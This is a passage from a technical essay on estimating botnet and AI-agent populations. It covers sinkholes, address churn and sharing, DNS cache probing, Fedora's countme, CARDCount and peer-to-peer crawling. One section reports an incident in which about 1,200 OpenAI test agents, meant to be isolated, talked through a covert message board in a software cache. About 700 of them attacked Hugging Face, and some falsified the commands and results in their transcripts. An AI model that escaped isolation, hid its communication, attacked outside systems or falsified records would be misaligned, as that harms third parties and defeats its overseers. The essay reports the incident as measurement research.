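| Poland | 44,117 | 6,365 | 6.93 |
| United Kingdom | 21,465 | 4,792 | 4.48 |
| Netherlands | 4,073 | 2,331 | 1.75 |
| All countries | 1,247,642 | 182,800 | 6.83 |

Counting addresses made Italy and Germany seem the worst affected, although the United States had more infected machines than either. Dividing every country's count by the worldwide average of 6.83 addresses per bot would have left the ranking unchanged. It would also have given Germany about 47,700 bots, nearly twice the true number, and the Netherlands about 600, a quarter of the true number.

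The extreme cases came from providers that assign a new address at almost every connection. One computer used 694 addresses in ten days. A bot that reports every 20 minutes connects about 720 times in that period, so this computer's address must have changed nearly every time. Another 705 machines each used more than a hundred addresses.

Each Torpig bot also reported its computer's local network address. For 144,236 bots, or 78.9 per cent, this was a private address, so the machine was behind NAT, a VPN, a proxy or a firewall. Among them, Stone-Gross and colleagues found 9,336 bots that shared 2,753 public addresses. An address count would have missed more than two-thirds of those bots. Across the whole botnet, though, churn inflated the address count far more than sharing reduced it.

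### Bots that never reach the sinkhole

An ID prevents counting one bot several times, but the count still misses bots that never connect. In a talk reported by Threatpost, Jose Nazario of the security company Arbor Networks gave several reasons why bots might not connect. Once a botnet's domain name is on a DNS blocklist, networks that use the list stop their machines from reaching the domain, even if it now leads to a sinkhole. Some internet providers divert bots to their own sinkholes. Machines that are switched off don't connect either, though counting over a longer period catches more of them.

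In April 2012, a rival sinkhole caused an undercount of Flashback, a botnet of Apple Macs. According to Doctor Web, the Russian antivirus company that discovered Flashback, each bot sent a unique machine ID, so counts from different sinkholes should have been comparable. Yet Symantec (2012) reported that infections had fallen to around 140,000, and Computerwoche gives Kaspersky Lab's figure as 30,000, while Doctor Web still put the number at about 650,000.

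Doctor Web (2012) traced the cause to the order in which the bots tried their servers. Like Torpig, Flashback worked through a list of domain names, and Doctor Web had registered the main ones at the top. The bots then contacted an unidentified third party's server, which accepted each connection and never closed it, so they kept waiting for a reply and didn't try the remaining names. Many of the other security companies' sinkholes were further down the list, so they recorded only bots that had not got stuck.

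Symantec accepted this explanation the same day and raised its count to 185,000 IDs over 24 hours. That count still covered only the bots that reached its sinkholes. Computerwoche reports that a Symantec director confirmed Doctor Web's much higher figure. Doctor Web's servers kept recording an average of 550,000 bots a day, so the stuck bots must have returned to the top of the list, perhaps when their owners restarted the Macs.

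Doctor Web's records also contain several valid sizes for the same botnet. In total, 817,879 bots had connected at some point. On 16 April, Doctor Web recorded 595,816 IDs and 717,004 addresses, so counting addresses over one day gave a figure 20 per cent too high. The published figure of 650,000 lies between the daily average and the running total, and Doctor Web didn't say what period it covered.

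Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reports that Nazario and others were working on standard methods for sinkholes. A useful check is to run the malware in a laboratory, list the servers in the order it contacts them, and find out who controls the ones before the sinkhole.

### Kimwolf and the limits of one captured domain

Many newer botnets have millions of members and several command servers, so only some of the bots may contact a sinkhole. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* describes a botnet made up mainly of Android television boxes. XLab took over one of the botnet's command domains on 1 December 2025. It counted an address only if the address connected and then used Kimwolf's own protocol, which excluded search engines and ordinary scanners.

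XLab recorded about 1.36 million addresses on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. These add up to 4.69 million, but many addresses appeared on more than one day, so there were about 2.7 million different addresses. XLab did not treat either total as a count of devices, because a device's address can change. It concluded from the busiest day that more than 1.8 million devices were infected.

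That day was unusual because somebody had taken down other Kimwolf command servers, and bots that lost contact with them connected to the one XLab controlled. XLab argued that the true number was even higher because some versions of the malware used other servers and some boxes were switched off.

The argument is reasonable, but 1.83 million is a count of addresses. If churn inflated it as much as it inflated Torpig's daily counts, it would represent about 1.34 million boxes. The total would then exceed 1.8 million only if more than 460,000 other boxes did not contact the sinkhole that day, or if several boxes shared an address in many homes. A gap that large is possible, because HUMAN Security found that nearly 500,000 devices in another botnet, BADBOX 2.0, contacted the sinkholes, almost half the number it believed were infected. "More than a million devices" would be a safer reading of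 the Kimwolf data.

Later, the operators moved the bots to new command servers, and the sinkhole's daily count fell to about 200,000 addresses. Someone who saw only this drop might have concluded that the botnet had collapsed.

### Inferring clients from DNS caches

In November 2025, one of Kimwolf's domain names overtook Google's in Cloudflare's ranking of the world's most popular domains. Kimwolf can't have had more users than Google, so such a ranking doesn't show how many machines made the lookups. DNS cache probing tries to estimate that number, and the observer doesn't need to control the domain or the server.

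A computer usually sends its DNS lookups to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider or employer runs. The resolver finds the address and stores it for a period called the time to live (TTL), which the domain's owner sets. During that period, the resolver answers further requests from its stored copy. After the TTL expires, the resolver doesn't look up the name again until a machine requests it, which tends to happen sooner when more machines use the name.

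Rajab, Monrose and colleagues (2008), in *Peeking Through the Cloud*, turned this into an estimate. They asked a resolver once per TTL whether it had the name in store, without making it look the name up. If it did, the reply included the time left before expiry, from which they calculated when the resolver had last fetched the name:

last fetch = time of probe − (TTL − time left)

The waiting time between an expiry and the next fetch is then

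wait = latest fetch − previous fetch − TTL

Dividing the number of waits by their total length gives λ, the rate at which all machines behind the resolver ask for the name. If one machine asks at an average rate of λc, the number of machines is

n = λ / λc

Suppose the TTL is 15 minutes and a probe at 9:10 finds the name cached with 5 minutes left. The resolver fetched it at 9:00 and will drop it at 9:15. If the next fetch is at 9:40, the wait between expiry and that fetch is 25 minutes. An average wait of 25 minutes means 2.4 requests an hour. Rajab and colleagues found in the logs of 470 IRC botnets that a bot connected about once every 6.4 hours, or 0.156 times an hour. Dividing 2.4 by 0.156 gives about 15 bots behind this resolver.

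The method ignores requests that arrive while the answer is cached, because the observer can't detect them. This doesn't bias the estimate if requests arrive independently and at random, because the average wait for the next one is the same whenever the observer starts timing. The method also assumes that every connection begins with a DNS request, that the machines use the local resolver, and that λc is correct for them. If the real rate per bot is twice the assumed rate, the estimate will be twice the true number.

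Rajab and colleagues first tested the method on a small department network, where they could log the real requests. They estimated 93 users of Google's site when there were 104, and 30 users of CNN's site when there were 26. They next tried it on two botnets whose sizes they knew from chat logs. They estimated about 8,400 bots in the first, against 12,700 in the logs, and 6,350 in the second, against 10,690. These estimates were about a third and two-fifths too low, mainly because their list didn't include every resolver on the internet. Only 768,000 of the 1.6 million resolvers they had found would answer such queries from outsiders correctly. Counting just the resolvers that had the botnet's domain name cached would have given 1,700 and 1,452.

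This kind of measurement misses Kimwolf. According to XLab, its bots send encrypted lookups directly to large public resolvers, so the local resolver never receives them. A lookup is also weaker evidence than a connection to a sinkhole. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes a warning that a lookup connected with Kimwolf means only that a device scanned its local network for others to infect, not that it found any.

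Counting AI agents this way first requires a suitable domain name. A model provider's domain is unsuitable because agents aren't its only users. A domain that serves updates for one harness would be better. But many agents run on timers, which can violate the assumption that requests are random. Suppose one agent behind a resolver checks for updates every 30 minutes, and the TTL is 25 minutes. Each time the stored answer expires, the next request comes 5 minutes later. From that gap, the formula gives a rate of 12 requests an hour, although the agent makes 2, so the estimate is six agents instead of one. The error shrinks when many agents with different starting times use the same resolver, since their combined requests look closer to random.

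### Counting through software updates

All copies of a particular harness may check one server for updates, and the company or project that runs the server could count them there. If it counted addresses, churn and sharing would distort the count, as they do for botnet researchers. If it gave each copy a permanent ID, as Torpig did, the count would be accurate, but the server could track each copy for years as it moved between networks.

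Fedora, a free operating system based on Linux, had estimated its number of installations from the addresses that contacted its update servers. The Fedora Project's *DNF Better Counting* (2019) gives address sharing and churn as reasons for finding a better method. The project ruled out unique IDs, writing, "We don't want to track; just count."

Fedora's solution, called countme, has each computer flag itself for counting once a week. A Fedora machine already contacts the update servers several times a week, and it adds a short flag to one of those requests. The server counts only the flagged requests. A machine that uses several addresses in a week still counts once, and ten machines behind one address count as ten, so the total needs no correction for address churn or sharing.

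The developer Michal Domonkos describes further precautions under the bug tracker entry that Cotton (2019) opened. The computer randomly picks which of about four weekly requests will carry the flag, because always marking the first would reveal when the machine had first connected that week. The flag also includes the installation's age, but only as one of four groups: the first week, weeks 2 to 4, weeks 5 to 24, and older. Unusual versions of the system don't report their names, since a rare name could identify a machine.

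The age groups help separate lasting installations from temporary ones. *FYI on how DNF countme avoids counting Fedora's QA* points out that test machines existing for less than a week either don't appear at all or appear only in the first group. However, because of the random choice, a computer that contacts the servers only once in a week has about a one in four chance of being in that week's count, if each of the four positions is equally likely.

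Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, instead estimates its number of users from total requests. Tor software regularly requests a directory of the network's servers, and the project divides the number of these requests by the number it expects from an average user. This method needs no new flag or user ID, but it depends on the expected number being right. Estimating the number of agents from their web requests has the same problem. Fedora avoids it because its software limits each machine to one flagged request a week.

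A harness maker could adopt Fedora's method and add two fields. The first would record the number of agents on the installation in broad groups, such as 1, 2 to 5, 6 to 20 and more than 20. The second would record whether the owner had sent any agent a message in the past week. This would be an imperfect sign of loose supervision, because an owner might read an agent's work without writing to it. With Fedora's four age groups, the flag would have 32 possible values. Some might be rare enough to identify particular owners, so the harness should merge those before sending anything.

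Copying Fedora's age counter unchanged would cause an error, though, because an agent can outlive the installation it runs on. If an owner keeps an agent's files but rebuilds its container every night, a counter inside the container would restart each time. The server could then receive up to seven first-week flags for one months-old agent. Storing the counter with the agent's files would prevent this, but a second copy of the agent would need its own new counter.

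Such a count would still miss owners who opt out or turn off update checks, and products built from the same code that use other update servers. It would also be easy to inflate, because without IDs nothing would distinguish real flags from those sent by a script. A well-meant scheme can also annoy its users. In a Fedora forum thread, *Opt-out countme is anything but easy*, a project member acknowledged that the software had measured age separately for each source of updates instead of once per system, and that this had also made opting out tedious.

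### What an operator's logs reveal

A company that runs both the harness and the model can use its own logs to count agents and how many of them did a particular thing. An example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outside researchers examine its records for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 communicated through a message board they had improvised in a software cache, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

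Outsiders could not get these numbers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed only one or two agents were directly involved. The company under attack can log connections and commands, but many agents may use the same server or stolen account.

Counting the entries on the message board would not have given the number of agents either. The board held about 1.2 million entries, or 1,000 for each agent that took part. Most were fragments, because agents split every file they shared into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After METR reassembled the pieces, it had just over 70,000 messages and files, still almost 60 per agent.

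To count the agents, the investigators needed transcripts, which record what each agent did. OpenAI had found an early set of about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, METR took random messages from the board and looked in the set for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Most of these transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and found that the set covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

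OpenAI then searched for every transcript from the test that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196. With these added to its collection, METR traced another 100 random messages and concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

This check is worth copying whenever someone counts agents from logs, but a search that finds 95 per cent of the activity may find a smaller share of the agents. An agent that wrote 500 messages is far more likely to appear in a random sample of messages than one that wrote two. If the search had missed a hundred quiet agents, the sample might not have revealed it. Agents also communicated in a few other places, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained commands or results that the agents had deliberately falsified, though only in small experiments.

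The count of 700 attackers is probably less certain than the count of 1,200 participants. A text search can find agents that used the board, but someone has to interpret an agent's actions to decide whether it joined an attack. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Model providers would find it harder to count their customers' agents this way. OpenAI ran the agents itself and had a separate transcript for each. When a customer runs the harness, the provider receives model calls under an account and first has to work out which calls belong to the same agent. It could group calls that share instructions and a continuing history, but two agents with identical instructions might look like one, and an agent whose harness clears its history might look like several.

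### Receiving malware traffic and intercepting agents

Stone-Gross and colleagues legitimately bought the domains that Torpig bots contacted, and their sinkhole received traffic that the owners of the infected computers had never agreed to send. Diverting this traffic kept stolen data from the criminals, but it gave the researchers login details for 8,310 accounts at financial institutions. They followed two principles: to minimise harm to victims and to the targets of attacks, and to collect enough information to notify those affected. They encrypted the data and worked with internet providers and law enforcement. They decided against sending the bots an empty configuration file, which might have stopped some of the thefts, because they couldn't predict its effects on a critical machine such as a hospital server.

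Taking over an ordinary AI agent's update server or model connection would be very different. The agent's owner chose to install it and relies on it. The traffic may include private emails, business documents and passwords meant only for a particular company. An outsider who intercepted this traffic would interrupt a service people want and, in many countries, probably break laws on wiretapping or unauthorised computer access.

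Buying a domain to get around this is not always safe. If the maker of an abandoned harness let its domain expire, a researcher could register it as easily as Stone-Gross and colleagues registered Torpig's, and the remaining agents would connect. Some might send their owners' data or wait for instructions. The researcher could record the minimum needed for a count, discard the contents and send no commands, but would still be handling data from people who had not consented. For harnesses still in use, it is better to ask whoever runs the server to publish totals.

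Criminals who use agents are unlikely to cooperate with such a count, and their software may have no update server where it could be counted. Other methods exist for those cases. For example, Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for publicly exposed copies of 15 harnesses built for hacking.

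## Correct for addresses that change or are shared

Torpig bots sent a machine ID and Fedora computers flag themselves once a week, but most observers have only a list of IP addresses and the times they appeared. Researchers can correct such a list for address churn fairly well if they know how long each network lets its customers keep an address. They can often detect address sharing too, but the addresses alone don't show how many machines share each one.

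### Three ways to count addresses

The simplest method is to count every distinct address seen during the observation window. Böck and colleagues reviewed 14 papers with botnet size estimates and found that 11 used only this method. The most common window was 24 hours. Some researchers shorten the window to between 15 minutes and an hour to limit churn, but they then miss every machine that is off at the time. In a worldwide botnet, many machines are always off because it is night where they are.

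A peak count is the largest number of addresses active at the same time. The researcher treats an address as active until it has been silent for a set time, such as two hours. Address changes hardly affect the result because a machine normally has one address at a time. But a peak count misses machines that are off at the busiest moment. If a botnet has 1,000 bots in Germany and 1,000 in Japan, and all of them run only in the local evening, the peak count is 1,000.

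The per-network peak fixes this problem. The researcher finds the peak for each autonomous system and adds the peaks, which gives 2,000 in the example. This method still undercounts if machines on the same network run at different times, or if the observer can detect only some of them at any moment.

### From addresses to machines

Böck and colleagues developed CARDCount (Considering Address Reassignment Duration when Counting). It divides the window count by the number of addresses one machine is likely to have used.

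Suppose a network changes each customer's address after a time d, and a researcher observes it for a time T. An address assignment overlaps the window if it starts at any point from d before the window opens until the window closes, a span of d + T. Some assignments fall entirely inside the window, while others overlap only its beginning or end. Adding up the overlap for every possible starting time gives d × T, so the average is

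average overlap = (d × T) / (d + T)

A machine that is online for the whole window needs enough assignments to fill the time T. Dividing T by the average overlap gives (d + T) / d addresses per machine, and therefore

machines = addresses × d / (d + T)

With 24-hour assignments and a seven-day window, the fraction is 1/8, so 8,000 addresses mean 1,000 machines. Each machine uses eight addresses, not seven, because the window normally starts partway through one assignment and ends partway through another. Dividing by seven would give 1,143 machines, 14 per cent too many.

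Few networks are this regular, so CARDCount uses a sample of real assignment durations from each autonomous system and averages the fraction over the sample:

machines in one network = addresses × mean of d / (d + T)

The total is the sum over all networks. At Deutsche Telekom, for example, two-thirds of assignments lasted 24 hours and many of the rest lasted longer. Böck and colleagues calculated that seven addresses seen there in a week represent 1.59 machines on average. If every assignment had lasted 24 hours, the average would have been 0.875 machines.

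The durations come from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measurement devices, called probes, that volunteers connect to their internet connections. Every hour, each probe contacts a server that returns the public address the request came from. Each probe has a permanent ID, so researchers can tell when its address changes.

### A test with a known answer

Since the number of probes is known, Böck and colleagues could also treat the probes as bots and check how well each method counted them. They used 2018 data from about 1,800 probes in 39 networks. To make the task harder, they hid each probe at random, so that an observer had a 30 per cent chance of seeing it in any given hour. The table shows each estimate divided by the true number, so 1.00 is a perfect result.

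| Method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | 1 day, 30% of probes visible each hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window count | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 | 1.10 |
| Peak count | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Per-network peak | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

When every probe was visible, the per-network peak was the most accurate method. Volunteers leave their probes on nearly all the time, so almost all the probes in a network are online together at some point. CARDCount gave a slightly low estimate because a probe that is off for part of the window uses fewer addresses than the formula predicts.

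Hiding the probes ruined both peak counts but hardly affected CARDCount, which needs to see each address only once. If a probe keeps its address for 24 hours, the chance of missing it in all 24 hours is about 0.02 per cent. If it keeps the address for only four hours, the chance of missing it in all four rises to 24 per cent.

Böck and colleagues present the hidden probes as a simulation of both missed observations and bots going offline. The simulation is better evidence about missed observations, because the hidden probes kept running and changing addresses on schedule, whereas a bot that goes offline for good stops producing addresses.

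The test also gave CARDCount nearly ideal data, because the same probes supplied both the durations and the addresses to count. Böck and colleagues then altered the durations to simulate worse data. Changes of two hours made little difference, but adding 24 hours or subtracting 12 shifted the estimates noticeably. Such errors matter even more in a network where every assignment lasts 24 hours. For the 8,000 addresses in the earlier example, an assumed duration of 48 hours would give 1,778 machines, and 12 hours would give 533.

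CARDCount gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, but this covers only the uncertainty from sampling the durations. When Böck and colleagues hid probes so that only 80 or 50 per cent were visible each hour, the true number fell outside the interval, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the estimate is close to the true number.

### Hajime and Mirai

Böck and colleagues then applied the methods to early 2018 data on Hajime and Mirai, two botnets of internet-connected devices. Other researchers had collected Hajime's addresses by crawling its peer-to-peer network and Mirai's by recording its scans. The figures for one and seven days are averages.

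| Botnet and method | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajime, window count | 4,592 | 11,290 | 33,496 |
| Hajime, CARDCount | 4,108 | 5,930 | 7,269 |
| Hajime, per-network peak | 3,096 | 3,351 | 3,521 |
| Mirai, window count | 3,387 | 11,396 | 37,389 |
| Mirai, CARDCount | 2,980 | 5,769 | 8,654 |
| Mirai, per-network peak | 1,837 | 2,187 | 2,673 |

Over one day, the highest estimate for each botnet was less than twice the lowest. Over 28 days, it was more than nine times the lowest for Hajime and 14 times for Mirai. Readers should therefore compare the time windows and methods behind two published sizes before concluding that a botnet has grown or shrunk.

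Böck and colleagues say that CARDCount was 51.6 per cent more accurate than the per-network peak for Hajime over 28 days, and 69.1 per cent more accurate for Mirai. These percentages are the gaps between the two estimates. Nobody knows the true size of either botnet, so the percentages measure accuracy only if CARDCount is right. The probe test gives some reason to believe CARDCount is closer to the true size, since both botnets had rapid turnover and the observers missed some activity, but it doesn't show how much closer.

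The figures also cover only a small part of each botnet. Böck and colleagues used duration data only from networks with at least 20 probes. Those networks contained just 1.5 per cent of Hajime's 2.25 million addresses and 3.9 per cent of Mirai's 1.05 million. If the 28-day ratio of machines to addresses held for all of Hajime, the botnet would have had about 490,000 devices, but that is a guess. Most of the probes were in Europe and North America, while Hajime's ten most infected countries included Brazil, Iran and India, where providers may reassign addresses on different schedules.

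To check whether the durations applied to the bots, Böck and colleagues compared them with address changes in the botnet data, but could do so for only seven networks with Hajime and six with Mirai. The average durations differed by 8.6 hours for Hajime and 16 hours for Mirai. They could measure how long a bot had kept an address only if it also used an address before and after that one under the same ID, and few bots with long assignments stay infected and connected for that long. In one network, the botnet data lacked many of the seven-day assignments that the probes had recorded.

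For networks without duration data, Böck and colleagues recommend using the per-network peak. They also suggest publishing all three figures (the window count, the per-network peak and CARDCount) so readers can compare botnets on the same basis.

### Seven bots that look like one

CARDCount assumes that each machine is present for the whole window. Suppose malware infects seven computers, one after another for a day each, in a network that assigns each address for 24 hours. The researcher records seven addresses in a week, and CARDCount gives an estimate of 7/8 of a machine. The footprint is seven, but only one bot was active at any moment, so the estimate is close to the live population in this example.

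Böck and colleagues recommend a shorter window when turnover is high. A one-day window reduces the error, but daily estimates can't be added up to get a weekly footprint. CARDCount's estimates rose with window length, from 2,980 to 8,654 for Mirai, which suggests many new infections. The 28-day figures are therefore probably too low as footprints.

The size of this error can differ between countries. In an eight-month study reported in the doctoral thesis *On IP-Based Botnet Measurements* (Böck, 2024), bots' lifetimes and turnover depended on their country and network. Two countries with the same number of infections over a month could therefore get different estimates, even with perfect duration data for both.

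### Addresses with many users

Some internet providers also use NAT in their own networks, called carrier-grade NAT, so that many households share one public address. They do this because IPv4, the older and still common address system, has only 4.3 billion addresses. Giotsas and Fayed report in *One IP address, many users* that hundreds or even thousands of users may be behind one address. Carrier-grade NAT is most common in places that came online late and received few addresses, including much of Africa.

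*Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (Hsu, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) measures how much traffic comes from such addresses, using the logs of a large content delivery network, a company that serves websites' files from many locations. In July 2025, heavily shared addresses made up 1.6 per cent of active IPv4 addresses but sent 41 per cent of IPv4 requests. Their share of requests rose from 36 per cent in January 2024 to 45 per cent in October 2025, so sharing is a growing problem for anyone who counts by address.

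Hsu and colleagues identify massively shared addresses by the daily rhythm of human activity. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly over the day. They split each address's hourly request counts into regular cycles of different lengths. They label the address as massively shared if the strongest cycle lasts 24 hours and the three strongest together explain more than 70 per cent of the variation.

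To find out how many users this takes, they combined the traffic of addresses that each belonged to a single subscriber. The combined traffic consistently met the criteria once it included 45 to 160 subscribers, depending on the network. A positive result therefore means that at least 50 to 100 subscribers share the address, but the test can't distinguish 100 from 10,000. Giotsas and Fayed built a classifier that sorts addresses into carrier-grade NAT, VPN or proxy, and ordinary with 98 per cent accuracy, but it doesn't count users either.

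To count the machines behind a shared address, a researcher needs a second identifier. Hajime bots have IDs, but they often get new ones when they restart, so two IDs at one address could belong to the same device. Böck and colleagues looked for addresses where one ID appeared, then another, then the first again, which shows that two bots were active over the same period. The researchers found this pattern at 9.5 per cent of Hajime's addresses, spread over two-thirds of its networks.

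The file-sharing system BitTorrent offers another identifier, the user ID. In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) looked for addresses that seemed to have several BitTorrent users, each on a different port number. Computers and routers use port numbers to direct data to the right program. The researchers contacted every port at an address and counted the address as shared only if different ports replied with different user IDs. Of 48.7 million addresses, 2 million met this test. The true number of shared addresses is certainly higher, because the test can't detect people who don't use BitTorrent.

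Researchers have to correct for sharing and churn together. Suppose three bots share an address that changes every 24 hours. They produce eight addresses in a week, and multiplying by three to account for sharing gives 24 bots. Reducing the eight addresses to one household before multiplying gives the correct count of three. Carrier-grade NAT can complicate this, because it may move a customer between addresses within minutes. Böck and colleagues removed more than 3,000 addresses from the Mirai data for this reason.

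### Agents on servers, in homes and behind gateways

AI agents run in more varied places than most bots, so the choice of correction matters more. Suppose 2,000 agents run continuously, each on its own machine. Half are on rented servers with fixed addresses, and half are on home computers whose internet providers change their addresses every 24 hours. In a week, the servers produce 1,000 addresses and the home computers 8,000, for a window count of 9,000.

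Dividing all 9,000 addresses by eight, as if every agent ran at home, gives 1,125. Averaging the two fractions, 1 for servers and 1/8 for homes, and applying the average to every address gives about 5,060. Applying each fraction only to addresses from its own kind of network gives the correct total of 2,000. A peak count would also give 2,000 if the observer could detect every agent at once, but a website records an agent only when the agent visits.

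Home networks differ in how often their addresses change. Ramanathan and colleagues followed 15,703 RIPE Atlas probes for 16 months and found that 59 per cent never changed address. Another 16.6 per cent averaged 78 addresses each and accounted for about two-thirds of all the addresses. Applying one correction to all home agents would therefore be badly wrong for most of them.

Homes increasingly also have IPv6, the newer address system, in which a provider typically gives each customer a block of addresses. Observers should count these blocks rather than single addresses. *StarLoc* (2026), a study of the satellite internet provider Starlink, followed 18,934 customer blocks that were active in October 2025 and found that 77.8 per cent were still active a year later. This suggests that churn may be low, but Starlink could have reassigned some of the blocks to different customers.

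Servers don't always keep their addresses either. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year for exposed copies of Ollama, a program that runs language models on the owner's machine. They found 152,137 addresses in total but only about 13,250 on an average day. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day, and the median was five days.

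The data centres of large cloud companies accounted for at least 27 per cent of the addresses seen once but only 5 per cent of those seen on more than 180 days. Between the same two groups, the share from companies that rent out virtual servers rose from 4 to 21 per cent. Treating a server's address as fixed is therefore more reasonable for an ordinary rented server than for a temporary cloud machine.

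Xu and colleagues could not tell why an address disappeared. The owner might have deleted the server, blocked outside access or received a new address, and CARDCount should correct only for the new address. The durations that Böck and colleagues used come only from probes in homes, so they don't help here. An observer could get records from cloud companies, or rent machines and log how long each keeps its address.

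One server may also host several agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 addresses, or 1.4 per address. According to SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, scanning found more than 40,000 copies in the first 24 hours, so churn had little time to distort the ratio. But the ratio may be very different for agents behind a home router or a company's gateway, which such scans miss.

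Agents in an AI company's data centre may share addresses on a much larger scale. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) had six web-browsing agents visit test websites. ChatGPT Agent always arrived from a single cloud network. An address count there mostly reflects how the company has arranged its gateways, so it could stay the same even if the number of agents doubled.

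The rhythm test may detect some of these gateways. Hsu and colleagues found that an AI search engine's bot met their criteria, because it fetches pages when people ask questions, which is mostly during the day. Agents that run on timers are just as active at night, so a gateway with thousands of them could have nearly flat traffic and fail the test.

Residential proxies, which pass a customer's traffic through other people's home connections, cause the opposite error. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, the cloud versions of two agents, BrowserUse and Skyvern, arrived from 35 and 34 networks respectively, and almost none of their addresses appeared to belong to data centres. CARDCount would correct for how long each home provider assigns an address, but the proxy service decides when an agent changes address. If one agent used 35 home addresses in a day, each with a 24-hour assignment, CARDCount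 would still estimate 17.5 agents.

### Agents that exist for one task

Short-lived agents cause the same problem as the seven bots. Seven addresses from a residential network that assigns addresses for 24 hours could come from one agent that wakes for ten minutes every day, or from seven agents in different homes that each ran only once. CARDCount estimates 7/8 of an agent in both cases, which is close to the true count of one but far below seven.

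For large numbers of temporary agents, CARDCount's result may match neither the footprint nor the live population. If 7,000 agents each run once for ten minutes during the week, in 7,000 different homes, they produce 7,000 addresses. CARDCount gives 875, while the footprint is 7,000 and the average live population is about seven.

Long-lived agents cause a similar error if they rarely visit the site where the observer is counting. A home agent may use eight addresses in a week, but if it visits the site only twice, the site records at most two of them. CARDCount then counts it as at most a quarter of an agent. Böck and colleagues' test with hidden probes avoided this problem because even a 30 per cent chance of detection each hour was enough to detect almost every address.

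The following table compares five groups of 1,000 agents over one week. Home addresses change every 24 hours, agents share addresses only at the gateway, and the observer records every address.

| Where and how the 1,000 agents run | Addresses in a week | CARDCount estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, on rented servers with fixed addresses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Continuously, on home computers | 8,000 | 1,000 |
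| Once for ten minutes, on home computers | 1,000 | 125 |
| In a data centre, behind 10 fixed gateway addresses | 10 | 10 |
| In a data centre, through 50 home proxy addresses each | 50,000 | 6,250 |

An observer should therefore separate gateways and known proxies from the other addresses before correcting anything. If each remaining address belongs to one agent at a time, the window count is an upper limit on the footprint of the agents that visited. CARDCount is usually a lower limit, provided the durations are not too long. If the two are far apart, the observer needs evidence about how long agents last and how often they visit, which a list of addresses can't supply.

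## Enumerate a peer-to-peer network with crawlers and sensor nodes

Each bot in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a list of other bots. Researchers can use these lists to find the botnet's members, since there is no command server to replace with a sinkhole. A crawler is a program that requests the lists from bots, and a sensor node is a member that researchers plant in the botnet for other bots to contact. The two methods can give very different totals for the same botnet.

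### A crawl of six machines

Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues describe crawling in *SoK* as a search through a graph, in which each bot is a point and each address on its list is an arrow to another bot. The crawler starts with a few known addresses, which researchers can get from the malware. It requests the list from the bot at each address, adds any new addresses to its own list, and repeats this until it finds no new ones.

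Suppose a botnet has six members, two of them behind NAT:

| Machine | Accepts contact from outside? | Addresses on its list |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | B, C |
| B | Yes | C, D |
| C | Yes | A, B |
| D | Yes | A, C |
| E | No, behind NAT | B, D |
| F | No, behind NAT | C, D |

A crawler that starts at A learns of B and C, then gets D's address from B. C and D list no new addresses, so the crawl ends with four machines. E and F can collect orders by contacting the others, but no machine lists their addresses. Even if B did list E, the crawler couldn't confirm that E was a live bot, because E's router would block an unsolicited message.

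Now suppose the researcher adds a sensor node, S, which announces itself to A, B, C and D. If B adds S to its list, E may receive S's address the next time it asks B for more peers. E then contacts S during its routine checks, and S records E. F can learn of S from C or D in the same way.

A sensor finds more bots when the bots spread its address more widely. Sality bots pass on one address at a time, and only if it belongs to a peer with a record of answering correctly. Rossow and colleagues' sensor therefore had to follow the protocol strictly to earn a good reputation.

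A real crawl has no clear stopping point. Rossow and colleagues crawled eleven botnets for 24 hours, and the count leveled off quickly in only one family, Kelihos. In the others, new addresses kept appearing as bots joined or changed address. A slow crawl counts members that were present at different times, so its total is larger than the live population but may still be far below the footprint.

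### Storm's 900,000 IDs

Storm was a spam botnet that appeared in January 2007. Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues tracked it with a crawler named Stormdrain, which they describe in *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*. Over a typical day, counting different IDs would have given more than 900,000 bots, and counting IP addresses would have given more than 300,000. The actual number was probably below 40,000.

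The comparison is slightly unfair, because the 40,000 figure counts bots online at one time and the larger figures cover a whole day. Turnover and address churn explain some of the difference in addresses, but they can't explain the number of IDs. Each Storm bot was supposed to choose its ID at random from 2¹²⁸ numbers, but a flaw in the code limited the choice to 32,767. More than 867,000 of the 900,000 IDs must therefore have belonged to something other than Storm bots.

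Until October 2007, bots in the Storm botnet shared a network with ordinary file-sharing programs, because both used the Overnet protocol. In one 24-hour sample, only 35 per cent of the network's members were infected. Kanich and colleagues tried two rules for separating the bots from the file-sharers. The first counted a member as a file-sharer if it published descriptions of files, but this labelled 94 per cent of all members as Storm bots, which was too many. The second counted a member as a bot if it made searches that only Storm bots made, and it identified a single bot. The problem disappeared when Storm's operators began to encrypt its messages, which moved new bots to a separate network and left about 5,000 older ones behind.

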